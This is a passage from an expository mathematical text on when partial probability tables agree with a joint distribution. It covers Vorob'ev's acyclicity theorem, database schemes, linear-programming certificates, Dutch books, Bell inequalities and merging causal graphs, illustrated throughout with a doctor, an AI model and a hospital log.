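In this scheme, each new set only needs to share a variable with the earlier ones, but in some acyclic schemes that is not enough. Suppose the pieces cover {X,Y}, {Y,Z} and {X,Y,Z}. Combining the two pairs first makes X and Z independent given Y, which may contradict the piece over all three variables. Starting with the largest piece is safer. The database theorist Ronald Fagin characterised the schemes for which every connected order works, known as γ-acyclic schemes. Atserias and Kolaitis (2025), in *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions*,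 extended his result from plain tables to a large class of tables with values attached to their rows, including tables of probabilities.

The construction also limits what we can learn about causes from the pieces. In the joint distribution built from {X,Y} and {Y,Z}, distress and the AI's state are independent given the marker, whatever the probabilities are. Data on these two sets alone can therefore never refute the claim that the marker accounts for the whole association between X and Z. Budroni and colleagues use the same idea to work out, for schemes in general, which causal structures are consistent with any pieces one might find.

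### Why every cyclic scheme allows a conflict

To prove the other half of the theorem, we must show that every cyclic scheme has at least one family of pieces that agree on their overlaps but have no joint distribution.

For the triangle {X,Y}, {Y,Z}, {X,Z}, we can adapt the earlier example from Jha and Nechita, in which three yes-or-no variables were all supposed to differ. If we swap the two values of Y, then X always equals Y in the human's piece, Y always equals Z in the AI's piece, and X and Z always differ in the log. The doctor finds distress exactly when the marker is high, and the AI is in state 1 exactly when the marker is high, but in the log the AI is in state 1 exactly when the patient is not in distress. The pieces still agree on every overlap, but X = Y and Y = Z imply X = Z, so no world satisfies all three pieces and no joint distribution exists.

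To find a conflict in other cyclic schemes, we draw a graph with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that occur together in some set. A clique is a group of variables that all have lines to one another. A chord of a cycle is a line between two of its variables that are not neighbours on the cycle, and a graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more variables has a chord. A scheme is acyclic exactly when its graph is chordal and every clique lies inside some set of the scheme.

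| Scheme | Graph is chordal | Every clique lies inside a set | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| {X,Y}, {Y,Z} | yes | yes | yes |
| {X,Y}, {Y,Z}, {X,Z} | yes | no | no |
| {X,Y}, {Y,Z}, {Z,W}, {X,W} | no | yes | no |
| {X,Y}, {Y,Z}, {X,Z}, {X,Y,Z} | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose first that some clique is not contained in any set, and take a smallest such clique, with n variables. Removing any one variable leaves a smaller clique, which is contained in some set. So, restricted to these n variables, the scheme consists of all groups of n − 1 of them. Geometrically, this is the boundary of a simplex. For n = 3 it is the three sides of a triangle, and for n = 4 it is the four faces of a tetrahedron, both without the interior.

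*Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* constructs a conflict on this boundary using remainders, an idea from Tseitin's 1968 work on tautologies that are hard to prove. For n = 4, the variables take the values 0, 1 and 2. The piece over one of the four triples is uniform over the combinations whose sum leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3. The pieces over the other triples are uniform over the combinations whose sum is divisible by 3. Any two triples share two variables. Once these two have values, exactly one value of the remaining variable in each triple gives the required remainder, so every piece assigns 1/9 to each of the nine combinations of the shared variables, and the pieces agree. If one world satisfied all four pieces, the four sums would add up to a multiple of 3, because each variable occurs in three of the triples. But the required remainders add up to 1, so no such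 world exists. The same argument works for any n with n − 1 in place of 3, and for n = 3 it gives the conflict on the triangle. Vorob'ev's original proof for this case used linear algebra and needed longer calculations.

Yes-or-no variables can also conflict on the tetrahedron. Suppose that, for any three of the four variables, all three are "yes" with probability 0.7, and each is the only "yes" with probability 0.1. These three-variable distributions agree on every pair. The probabilities sum to 1, so every triple must contain either one or three yeses. This happens only in the world where all four variables are "yes", so a joint distribution would have to give that world probability 1, contradicting the 0.7. *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions* (Kharoof and Okay, 2026) constructs conflicts between yes-or-no variables on the boundaries of larger simplices.

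If instead the graph is not chordal, it contains a cycle of four or more variables with no chord. The scheme restricted to these variables consists of the pairs around the cycle, as in {X,Y}, {Y,Z}, {Z,W}, {X,W}. Suppose every variable is a fair coin, and neighbours are always equal on every link except one, where they always differ. The equalities force the two ends of that remaining link to be equal, so again no world satisfies every piece.

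Either conflict extends to the full scheme. We give every variable outside the clique or cycle the constant value 0, and give each set the distribution that the conflicting pieces assign to whichever of their variables it contains. The resulting pieces still agree on their overlaps. If they had a joint distribution, its marginal on the clique or cycle would be a joint distribution for the conflicting pieces, which we have just shown does not exist. This completes the proof.

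### Join trees and Vorob'ev's definition

Acyclic schemes can also be recognised by a join tree. This is a tree whose nodes are the sets of the scheme, arranged so that for each variable the sets containing it form a connected part of the tree. A scheme is acyclic exactly when it has a join tree. For the scheme with the treatment record, the tree is a line:

{X,Y} — {Y,Z} — {Z,W}

The triangle has no join tree, because a tree with three nodes must be a line, and the two sets at the ends always share a variable that the middle set lacks.

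A join tree also reduces the work of checking that the pieces agree. If two sets share some variables, every set on the path between them contains those variables. So if neighbours in the tree agree, all pairs agree. With ten sources, checking neighbours takes nine comparisons instead of 45.

Vorob'ev's definition of a regular scheme amounts to removing the leaves of such a tree. A scheme is regular if all its variables can be deleted by repeating one step. Among the sets that lie inside no other set, the step picks one whose overlaps with the others all lie inside a single one of them, then deletes the variables that occur only in the chosen set. Researchers had long treated "regular" and "acyclic" as equivalent, but Atserias and Kolaitis could find no published proof, so they gave one in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*. They also noticed that Vorob'ev's printed definition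 omits a condition it needs to work.

### The same theorem for databases

Database theorists arrived at the same condition two decades after Vorob'ev, apparently without knowing his work. Their tables are lists of rows without probabilities, and they asked when a set of tables can all be obtained from one large table, called a universal relation, by dropping columns and duplicate rows. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (1983) that agreement on shared columns guarantees a universal relation if and only if the tables' columns form an acyclic scheme.

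This version is useful when a person can say which combinations are possible but can't give their probabilities. If a doctor lists the possible pairs of X and Y, and the AI's model gives the possible pairs of Y and Z, the two lists have a joint list of possible triples whenever they contain the same values of Y. The triangle still has no joint list, because X = Y, Y = Z and X ≠ Z can't all hold.

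For acyclic schemes, the database theorem also gives a way to repair lists that don't agree. A fixed sequence of steps, called a full reducer, deletes rows of one table that match no row of another, and the resulting tables have a universal relation. But this repair discards possibilities without determining which source was mistaken, and it could leave the tables empty. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* left open whether full reducers exist for tables with more general values.

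That paper proves a common generalisation of Vorob'ev's theorem and the database theorem. It gives each row of a table a value from a positive semiring, a system of values with addition and multiplication in which nonzero values never add or multiply to zero. Using the values true and false gives the database theorem, and using nonnegative real numbers that sum to 1 gives Vorob'ev's. The paper treats two tables as equivalent if multiplying each by a nonzero constant can make them equal. This makes no difference for probability distributions, which already sum to 1, but it matters for whole-number counts, because a register of patients would be equivalent to the same register with every count doubled.

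Atserias and Kolaitis (2023), in *Consistency of Relations over Monoids*, dropped this allowance and required exact equality. They found that a scheme still has to be acyclic for agreement to be enough, but that for some systems of values this is not sufficient. The values must also have the transportation property, which means that whenever the row totals and column totals of an empty table have the same sum, one can fill in the table with permitted values that give those totals. Nonnegative real numbers and whole-number counts both have this property. It fails if, say, every value must be 0 or a sum of threes and fives. In a table with three rows that each total 5 and five columns that each total 3, a column total of 3 can't be split, so every entry would be 0 or 3, and no row could total 5.

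### What a cyclic scheme leaves open

A cyclic scheme allows incompatible pieces, but a particular family of pieces on it may still be compatible. For example, if X, Y and Z are fair coins and each of the three pieces makes its two variables independent, then the joint distribution of three independent coins matches all three pieces. The theorem is about all the families of distributions possible on a scheme. We can decide whether one particular family on a cyclic scheme is compatible only by looking at its probabilities, which for three yes-or-no variables means checking a few inequalities.

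Pieces that report exact frequencies in one population are compatible under any scheme if every member of the population has a value for every variable, because the frequencies of complete combinations then form a joint distribution. So if the three pieces in the example conflict, at least one of them is wrong, or they describe different patients, or a name means different things in different pieces. For example, a doctor who has seen the blood test may judge distress differently from one who hasn't. If the doctor saw the result for the patients in the human's piece but not for those in the log, the two pieces contain different variables, both called X.

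Quantum physics provides real cases in which every piece is correct but no joint distribution exists. Some quantum measurements can't be made together, so no population has recorded values for all of them. For idealised measurements, Xu and Cabello draw a graph with a line between any two that can be made together. They prove that whenever this graph is not chordal, some quantum measurements with this pattern produce pieces that have no joint distribution.

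The guarantee for acyclic schemes covers only the pieces, so a correspondence or a causal claim can still cause a conflict. Suppose the only pieces are {X,Y} and {Y,Z}, with X always equal to Y and Y always equal to Z. If the correspondence excludes patients who are in distress while the AI is in state 1, no joint distribution fits both the pieces and the correspondence, although the scheme is acyclic.

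### Choosing which joint records to collect

Whoever plans the data collection can often keep the scheme acyclic. Suppose we already have {X,Y} and {Y,Z} and want to learn how the doctor's judgement relates to the AI's state. Recording only X and Z together would close the triangle and make the scheme cyclic. If we also record the marker Y for the same patients, the new set {X,Y,Z} contains both old ones and the scheme stays acyclic. Any conflict then appears as a direct disagreement between two sources, for example between the new record and the human's piece about how often distress and a high marker occur together.

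One could also keep the scheme acyclic by never recording X and Z together. This guarantees a joint distribution, but only because we then never test the relation between the doctor's word and the AI's state. We usually want to know that relation, so it is better to record all three variables together where possible.

For longer cycles, we can triangulate the graph by adding lines until it is chordal, and then collect a joint record for each of its largest cliques. In the scheme {X,Y}, {Y,Z}, {Z,W}, {X,W}, a line between X and Z splits the cycle into two triangles, so we would collect {X,Y,Z} and {X,Z,W}. A line between Y and W would also work, so we can choose whichever variables are easier to observe together. A cycle of n variables needs n − 2 records of three variables each. For ten yes-or-no variables, that is eight tables of eight probabilities, or 64 in all, while a single table over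 all ten would have 1,024.

If data collection is starting from scratch, the simplest approach is to choose a few variables that every source can observe, such as the marker and the time of day, and record each remaining variable with them in its own set. Any two sets then share only the common variables, so the scheme is acyclic regardless of the number of sources. The disadvantage is that the data contain no direct evidence of how any two of the remaining variables relate.

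Removing a source can make an acyclic scheme cyclic. The scheme {X,Y}, {Y,Z}, {X,Z}, {X,Y,Z} is acyclic, but if the record over all three variables turns out to be unreliable and we remove it, the triangle that remains is cyclic. The scheme {X,Y}, {Y,Z}, {X,Y,Z} stays acyclic whichever sources we remove. Schemes with this property are called β-acyclic.

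## Deciding compatibility when the overlaps form a cycle

Whether pieces on a cyclic scheme have a joint distribution depends on their probabilities. We can check whether one exists by solving a linear programme, a standard computation for finding numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The software returns either a joint distribution or an inequality that proves there is none.

### The linear programme

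The unknowns are the probabilities of the joint worlds. Each entry of each piece provides one equation, because the probability of "distress and high marker", for example, is the sum of the probabilities of all joint worlds in which both hold. No unknown may be negative. Abramsky (2020), in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*, writes this as

M d = v, d ≥ 0,

where d lists the unknowns, v lists all the entries of all the pieces, and M is a table of zeros and ones that records which joint worlds belong to which entry. The entries of each piece sum to 1, so the unknowns do too, without a separate equation. If a correspondence excludes some worlds, we leave out their unknowns.

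Consider the triangle again, where X is the doctor's judgement of distress, Y the marker and Z the AI's state. Each variable is 1 with probability 1/2. The human's piece has X = Y with probability 0.9, the AI's piece has Y = Z with probability 0.9, and the hospital's log has X = Z with probability 0.7. There are eight unknowns and twelve equations. One of the equations is

d(1,1,1) + d(1,1,0) = 0.45,

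where the right side is the human's probability that X and Y are both 1. Only seven of the twelve equations are independent. *Decision Making for Inconsistent Expert Judgments Using Negative Probabilities* (2013) writes a similar example with exactly seven: one for the total, three for the single variables and three for the pairs.

We can solve the example by hand. In every world either all three variables agree or one of them differs from the other two. Let q_X be the total probability of the two worlds in which X is the odd one out, and define q_Y and q_Z in the same way. X differs from Y when either X or Y is the odd one out, so the pieces require

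q_X + q_Y = 0.1,

q_Y + q_Z = 0.1,

q_X + q_Z = 0.3.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives 2q_Y = −0.1, so q_Y would be −0.05. Probabilities can't be negative, so no joint distribution exists. If the log had X = Z with probability 0.8, q_Y would be 0, q_X and q_Z would each be 0.1, and all three variables would agree with probability 0.8. Splitting each of these totals equally between its two worlds would give a joint distribution.

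Eight unknowns and seven independent equations leave one number free. *Negative Probabilities and Contextuality* (2015) gives the general solution for three such variables and notes that, when the pieces are incompatible, some probabilities are negative whatever value the free number takes.

### Certificates of incompatibility

Farkas's lemma, from 1902, guarantees a proof of incompatibility whenever the programme has no solution. Assign a weight to every entry of every piece. In any joint world, exactly one entry of each piece is true, and we can call the sum of the weights of these entries the world's score. The lemma says that exactly one of the following holds:

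1. The pieces have a joint distribution.
2. There are weights that give every joint world a score of at least 0, although the average score, calculated from the pieces, is negative.

The two can't both hold, because a joint distribution would make the average score an average of nonnegative numbers, which can't be negative. At least one must hold because of the geometry of the compatible families. If each family of pieces is treated as a point whose coordinates are its entries, the compatible families form a convex set with flat faces. A plane separates this set from any point outside it, and the weights describe that plane.

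In the example, we give weight 1 to the entries of the human's piece in which X differs from Y, weight 1 to the entries of the AI's piece in which Y differs from Z, and weight −1 to the entries of the log in which X differs from Z. All other entries get 0. X can differ from Z only if X differs from Y or Y differs from Z, so no world has a negative score. Every joint distribution therefore satisfies

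P(X ≠ Z) ≤ P(X ≠ Y) + P(Y ≠ Z).

The pieces would need 0.3 ≤ 0.1 + 0.1, which is false, and the average score is −0.1.

*Symmetric observations without symmetric causal explanations* (2025) notes that finding the weights is itself a linear programme. According to *The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables*, most solvers return the weights automatically when they find no solution to the compatibility problem. The weights give an inequality that we can reuse on other pieces with the same scheme. But Fraser and Wolfe (2017) stress in *Causal Compatibility Inequalities Admitting of Quantum Violations in the Triangle Structure* that a single inequality can prove only incompatibility. To prove compatibility from inequalities, we need a complete set.

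In 1984, Kellerer extended the lemma to variables with infinitely many values. His theorem replaces the weights with a bounded function f_S for each piece S, which must also satisfy a mild continuity condition. As Berrett and Samworth (2022) state the theorem in *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random*, the pieces are compatible if and only if, whenever the functions have a nonnegative sum in every world, their expected values, each calculated from its own piece, also have a nonnegative sum.

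Certificates also have a purely logical form, like the earlier limit of 2 for three yes-or-no variables that can't all differ. If at most K statements in a list can be true at once, their probabilities add up to at most K. In the example, at most two of "X = Y", "Y = Z" and "X ≠ Z" can be true at once, but their probabilities add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. Abramsky reports a proof, from his work with Lucien Hardy, that every valid inequality with rational coefficients is equivalent to one of this kind, if a list may repeat statements. So whenever pieces agree on their overlaps but are incompatible, there is a list of statements, each about a single piece, whose probabilities add up to more than the number of them that can be true at once.

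### Certificates as bets

We can also read a certificate as a set of bets. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if some event happens, and each source's probability for the event is a fair price for buying or selling the ticket. We sell a ticket on "X differs from Z" for 0.3 to someone who relies on the log. We then buy a ticket on "X differs from Y" from the human and one on "Y differs from Z" from the AI, at 0.1 each, which leaves us with 0.1 before any ticket pays out.

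| World | We pay | We receive | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| X is the odd one out | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Y is the odd one out | 0 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Z is the odd one out | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

We gain at least 0.1 whatever happens, so this set of bets is a Dutch book. By de Finetti's coherence theorem, as stated in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022), either some choice of stakes produces a sure gain or a single probability distribution yields all the prices. This is Farkas's lemma again, with stakes in place of weights. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) points out that the fundamental theorem of asset pricing is the same result, with market prices in place of beliefs.

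Each source is coherent on its own, because it is an ordinary probability distribution over two variables. Only their combined loss is certain. If all three variables agree, the log's user loses 0.3 while the human and the AI each gain 0.1. If X differs from the other two variables, the human loses 0.9 while the log's user and the AI gain.

The conflict is also harder to notice than an ordinary disagreement. *Should we agree?* (2022) cites Ryder and Gillies's result that two people who assign different probabilities to the same proposition can accept bets that together guarantee them a loss (a Dutch book). But any two of our sources agree on everything they both cover. Any two of the pieces also have a joint distribution, so there is no Dutch book against just two of the sources. In an example from *Some Examples of Contextuality in Physics* (2015), an investor hires three experts, each of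 whom knows about two of three stocks. Their advice has no joint distribution, but no expert could discover this alone.

The problem is more serious for Deanna, who wants to rely on all three. If she adopts their probabilities, she will consider each ticket fairly priced. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) takes as a premise the Package Principle, under which she should then pay the sum of the individual prices for a set of bets. But bets that are each fair by a person's own probabilities can together produce a sure loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. An AI that combined the doctor's model, its own model and the log without checking them against one another would have the same problem.

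*Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* proves that if stakes of at most 1 per ticket never guarantee a gain of more than ε, we can make the prices coherent by changing them by at most ε in total. For our three tickets, the largest sure gain is 0.1, and lowering the log's price from 0.3 to 0.2 makes the prices coherent.

### From Boole to Bell

George Boole asked in 1862 what numerical relations must hold among the frequencies of logically connected events, and he called these relations "conditions of possible experience". In modern terms, according to *Are quantum correlations genuinely quantum?* (2012), he required the observed probabilities to be marginals of one master distribution.

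*Extended Boole-Bell inequalities applicable to quantum theory* (2009) derives Boole's inequalities for three yes-or-no variables by grouping the eight joint worlds into pairs that a statement about two variables can describe. For example, "X = 1 and Y = 1", "Y = 0 and Z = 0" and "X = 0 and Z = 1" each cover two worlds, and no world belongs to more than one of them. Hence

P(X=1, Y=1) + P(Y=0, Z=0) + P(X=0, Z=1) ≤ 1.

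Our pieces give 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.15 = 1.05. The sum leaves out the two worlds in which Y differs from the other two variables, so their combined probability would have to be −0.05, the negative probability we found earlier.

As *Possible Experience* (2009) points out, Vorob'ev showed exactly a century after Boole that nontrivial inequalities of this kind always come from cycles. Physicists reached the same inequalities from a different question. John Bell published his in 1964, in an argument about whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. *Bell's Theorem* argues that Bell's inequalities are the conditions for three pairwise distributions to come from one joint distribution. It credits Eugene Wigner with showing this in 1970 and Itamar Pitowsky with tracing the idea back to Boole.

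The best-known real case uses four variables. Alice and Bob each receive one particle of a pair. Alice measures either A or A′, and Bob measures either B or B′, with results +1 or −1. Neither of them can make both measurements on the same particle, so their experiments produce the pieces {A,B}, {A,B′}, {A′,B} and {A′,B′}, which form a cycle. Write ⟨AB⟩ for the average of the product of A and B. This equals the probability that the two results agree minus the probability that they differ. Every joint distribution satisfies the CHSH inequality of Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt:

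⟨AB⟩ + ⟨AB′⟩ + ⟨A′B⟩ − ⟨A′B′⟩ ≤ 2.

To prove the inequality, we write the left side for a single world as A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′). The second bracket is 0 if B and B′ are equal, and the first is 0 if they differ. The other bracket is 2 or −2, so the sum is 2 or −2 in every world, and its average can't exceed 2.

Quantum mechanics allows values up to 4 cos 45° = 2√2, or about 2.83. *All noncontextuality inequalities for the n-cycle scenario* (2012) gives a state and measurements that reach this maximum. Abramsky works through a simpler case. A and B always agree, A and B′ agree with probability 3/4, as do A′ and B, and A′ and B′ differ with probability 3/4. The left side is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. Experiments have confirmed violations of the inequality.

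*Spooky Action at No Distance* (2016) notes that Boole's conditions always hold when all the frequencies come from a single sample. Here, however, each of the four pieces comes from a different set of particle pairs.

Arthur Fine proved in 1982 that the four pieces have a joint distribution if and only if a hidden-variable model explains them. In such a model, each particle pair carries an unobserved state λ, and given λ, the result on one side is independent of both the measurement and the result on the other. If a joint distribution exists, we can take λ to be the complete list of values for A, A′, B and B′. Conversely, if a hidden-variable model exists, we can draw λ and then draw all four values independently given λ, which produces a joint distribution. *Probabilistic Inequalities and Upper Probabilities in Quantum Mechanical Entanglement* (2010) credits Suppes and Zanotti with the equivalence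 between joint distributions and such hidden variables. In our terms, each state λ together with the four results can serve as a world of a common refinement.

Idealised quantum measurements can't produce the conflict in the triangle. Xu and Cabello explain that if every two of these measurements can be made together, all of them can, so a joint distribution exists. Quantum mechanics therefore can't account for the conflict between the doctor, the AI and the log.

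### Longer cycles and variables with more values

We know the complete list of inequalities for any cycle of yes-or-no variables, and *The Exclusivity Principle and the Set of Quantum Correlations* (2015) and *Coherence and contextuality as quantum resources* (2025) both restate it. Each of the n variables takes the value +1 or −1, and each pair of neighbours has an average product. If we negate any odd number of these averages and then add all n together, the sum is at most n − 2 in every joint distribution.

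Each variable occurs in two of the products, so the product of all n is 1. With an odd number of minus signs, the signed products multiply to −1, so at least one of them must be −1. The other n − 1 are at most 1 each, so the sum of the signed products is at most n − 2.

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to choose the signs, and pieces that agree on their overlaps are compatible exactly when all of these inequalities hold. But we only need to check the one with the largest sum. To find it, we give each average the sign that makes its term positive. If this uses an even number of minus signs, we reverse the sign of the term closest to zero. In our triangle the averages are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, so we reverse the last one and get 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 1.2, which is more than the permitted 1.

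When variables have more than two values, the averages no longer contain enough information to decide compatibility. With three minus signs, the triangle inequality requires the three averages to add up to at least −1. *Against identification of contextuality with violation of the Bell inequalities* (2021) attributes this condition to Suppes and Zanotti, who derived it for values of +1 and −1 with average 0. Suppose instead that the three variables take the values −1, 0 and 1, one each, with all six orders equally likely. Each pair then has a correlation of −1/2, so the three correlations add up to −3/2, even though the six orders define a joint distribution. *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples* uses a counterexample with these correlations and adds that each number of values seems to need its own investigation. Kharoof, Ipek and Okay (2024), in *Extremal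 simplicial distributions on cycle scenarios with arbitrary outcomes*, have since characterised the incompatible families on a cycle that aren't mixtures of other families, for any number of values. All their nonzero probabilities equal 1/k for some whole number k of at least 2.

The triangle still has a simple exact test if one variable, say Y, is binary. Berrett and Samworth credit the test to earlier work, including a paper by Vlach from 1986. Pieces that agree on their overlaps are compatible if and only if

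P(X in A, Z in B) ≥ P(X in A, Y=1) + P(Z in B, Y=1) − P(Y=1)

for every set A of values of X and every set B of values of Z. The right side is the least possible overlap between "X in A" and "Z in B" among the cases with Y = 1. In our example, if A and B each contain only the value 1, the condition is 0.35 ≥ 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.40, which is false.

If X is a pain grade from 0 to 10 and Z has three values, there are 12,276 nontrivial conditions, but we can check compatibility without listing them. A joint distribution splits each entry of the table for X and Z into a part with Y = 1 and a part with Y = 0. The table for X and Y fixes the row totals of the Y = 1 parts, the table for Y and Z fixes their column totals, and no part can exceed the entry it came from. Finding parts that meet these constraints is a maximum-flow problem, like the one for two models joined by a correspondence.

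### Normally distributed variables

If the variables are continuous and every piece is a normal distribution, we can check compatibility with a matrix. Berrett and Samworth give an example with three variables that have mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlations are −0.707 between X1 and X2, 0.707 between X1 and X3, and 0.707 between X2 and X3. The pieces are pairwise consistent because every single variable has the same distribution in both pieces that contain it. A joint distribution would need the covariance matrix

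| | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | −0.707 | 0.707 |
| X2 | −0.707 | 1 | 0.707 |
| X3 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are about 1.71, 1.71 and −0.41, so it can't be a covariance matrix, because one of them is negative. The eigenvector for −0.41 is (1, 1, −1), and the variance of X1 + X2 − X3 would be 3 + 2(−0.707 − 0.707 − 0.707), or about −1.24. This is a certificate of the familiar kind, since (X1 + X2 − X3)² is never negative, yet the pieces give it a negative average.

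If no eigenvalue is negative, normal pieces that cover every pair of variables are compatible, because a joint normal distribution with that matrix exists. For other distributions, passing this test does not prove compatibility. The correlations in our yes-or-no triangle are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and their matrix has only positive eigenvalues. Three normal variables could therefore have these correlations, but no three yes-or-no variables that are each 1 half the time could.

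### The cost of an exact answer

With n yes-or-no variables, the linear programme has 2ⁿ unknowns, which is more than a billion for thirty variables. Pitowsky proved that the problem is NP-complete when the data are the probabilities of n events and of each pair of them happening together. A method that always solved it quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In Boole's own problem, which computer scientists call probabilistic satisfiability, the data can be the probabilities of any logical formulas. This is at least as hard as deciding whether a list of formulas can all be true, which is the special case where every formula has probability 1.

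Abramsky points out that the computation needed looks different when we compare it with the amount of data. Suppose ten observers each have two yes-or-no measurements, and each piece covers one measurement per observer. The pieces then contain about a million entries in total, and the programme has about as many unknowns. But if two observers have ten measurements each, the programme still has about a million unknowns, while the pieces contain only 400 entries. Human and AI sources will often resemble the second case, with small tables over many variables.

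Compatibility always has a short proof, because if a joint distribution exists, there is one that gives positive probability to at most as many worlds as there are equations. A certificate of incompatibility is also short, with one weight per entry, but checking that no world has a negative score may be as hard as the original problem. In practice, this check is easy when the weights involve only a few variables, as in the triangle.

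Finding all the inequalities for a scheme usually takes even more computation than deciding one case. The standard method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes the unknowns one at a time. Budroni and colleagues note that the computation it requires can grow as a double exponential, so it is practical only for small schemes.

### Cheaper tests

A solver can start with a small selection of worlds, instead of listing them all, and look for a joint distribution that uses only those. If there is one, the pieces are compatible. If not, the solver returns weights, and we look for a world outside the selection whose score under those weights is negative. If there is one, we add it and try again. If there is none, the weights prove that the pieces are incompatible. The search for a negative score can be slow, and stopping early may leave the question undecided, but it never gives a false answer.

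Other tests, known as relaxations, check only some of the conditions that a joint distribution must meet. For example, we can test every group of three variables separately, or check the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. If the pieces fail such a test, they are incompatible, but they might pass and still have no joint distribution.

Entropy inequalities are another relaxation. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain X remains on average once we know Y. Every joint distribution satisfies

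H(X | Z) ≤ H(X | Y) + H(Y | Z).

In our triangle this becomes 0.88 ≤ 0.47 + 0.47, which is true, so the test doesn't detect the conflict. It would fail even in the extreme case where X always equals Y, Y always equals Z, and X always differs from Z. All three entropies are then zero, because entropy doesn't distinguish "always equal" from "always different".

Entropies are useful mainly because they can handle causal claims. A causal claim often requires two variables to be independent, perhaps given a third. Written in probabilities, this requirement is an equation between products of unknowns, so the problem is no longer a linear programme, whereas the same requirement is linear in entropies. However, Budroni and colleagues note that the inequalities in common use describe the possible entropies only approximately, which is a further reason why passing the test does not prove compatibility.

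We can often shrink the problem without changing the answer. Berrett and Samworth prove that we can drop any variable that occurs in only one piece. If a variable occurs in every piece and has the same distribution in each, we can test each of its values separately. For example, if the human's piece, the AI's piece and the log all record infection, we can check one triangle for infected patients and another for the rest.

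We can also triangulate the graph, as Budroni and colleagues do, but use unknown tables for its maximal cliques in place of new joint records. The tables must reproduce the pieces and agree with each other on their overlaps. By Vorob'ev's theorem, any tables that meet these conditions have a joint distribution, so the pieces are compatible exactly when such tables exist. For a cycle of thirty yes-or-no variables, this test needs 28 tables of eight unknowns each, or 224 unknowns in total, while a full joint table would need more than a billion.

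We can apply this to Abramsky's four measurements by drawing a line between B and B′. In the triangle with A, A always equals B and differs from B′ with probability 1/4, so B and B′ must differ with probability exactly 1/4. In the triangle with A′, A′ differs from B′ with probability 3/4 and from B with probability 1/4, so B and B′ must differ with probability at least 1/2. No table for B and B′ can meet both requirements, so the four pieces are incompatible.

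The savings depend on the size of the largest clique after triangulation. If every pair among thirty variables has its own piece, the graph is already one clique of thirty, and splitting it doesn't help.

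## Merging two causal graphs

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Two correct graphs of the same patients can look different, because whether a cause counts as direct depends on which other variables the graph contains. To tell whether two graphs conflict, we first need to know how leaving out variables changes a graph.

### Leaving variables out of a graph

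Suppose infection causes inflammation, and inflammation causes both pain and a high blood marker. The doctor's graph is the chain infection → inflammation → pain. The AI's graph covers infection, pain and the marker. Since it lacks inflammation, it has direct arrows from infection to pain and from infection to the marker. It also needs a two-headed arrow, pain ↔ marker, to represent an omitted common cause, because patients with the same infection status differ in how inflamed they are, and this affects both pain and the marker.

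Two rules produce the smaller graph:

1. Draw X → Y if the full graph has a path of arrows from X to Y on which we leave out every variable in between.
2. Draw X ↔ Y if some omitted variable has a path of this kind to X and another to Y.

A two-headed arrow that is already in the full graph counts as an omitted variable. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, trace this kind of projection to work by Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma from 1995. For three variables, leaving out Z gives these results:

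| Full graph | Graph without Z |
|---|---|
| X → Z → Y | X → Y |
| X ← Z → Y | X ↔ Y |
| X → Z ← Y | no arrow |

Ordinary arrows can't always replace the two-headed one. Suppose a painkiller affects pain, a laboratory error affects the marker, and inflammation affects both pain and the marker. If we leave inflammation out of the graph, pain and the marker are still associated. An arrow from the marker to pain would imply that laboratory errors cause pain, and an arrow from pain to the marker would imply that painkillers affect the marker. Both are false, so no graph with only ordinary arrows is correct. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) describes such graphs as "not closed under marginalization".

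We can compare the doctor's graph with the AI's by removing the variables that appear in only one of them. Both graphs then reduce to infection → pain, so they agree about the variables they share, even though one has a chain where the other has a direct arrow.

*Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026) considers the extreme case in which we have a small graph for every pair of variables and want to know whether one large graph is compatible with them all. The first rule alone excludes many sets of pair graphs. If the pair graphs contain X → Y and Y → Z, the large graph has a path from X through Y to Z, so the pair graph for X and Z must contain X → Z.

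### When two experts' models merge

Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, give conditions for merging two structural causal models. Each expert is certain of her equations, and everything else that matters comes from outside variables, which her model doesn't explain. A context is one assignment of values to these outside variables. Model 1 is at least as informative as model 2 about a shared variable C if three conditions hold:

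1. If we leave out of model 1 every variable that model 2 lacks, the direct causes of C are the same as in model 2.
2. In model 1, every path from an outside variable to C goes through one of these direct causes.
3. If we set all the other shared variables to the same values in both models, C has the same value in both, whatever the context.

Two causal models can be merged if they allow the same values for each shared variable and if, for every shared variable that at least one of them explains, one model is at least as informative as the other. The merged model takes the equation for each explained variable they share from the more informative model, which can differ from variable to variable.

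One example concerns domestic violence. In the first expert's model, violence affects whether the victim calls the police, which affects whether an arrest follows. The second expert's model has a direct arrow from violence to arrest, then continues through formal and informal sanctions to repeated violence. The first model is more detailed about how violence leads to arrest, and the second about the consequences of arrest. If the equations agree, the merged graph contains both the call to the police and the sanctions.

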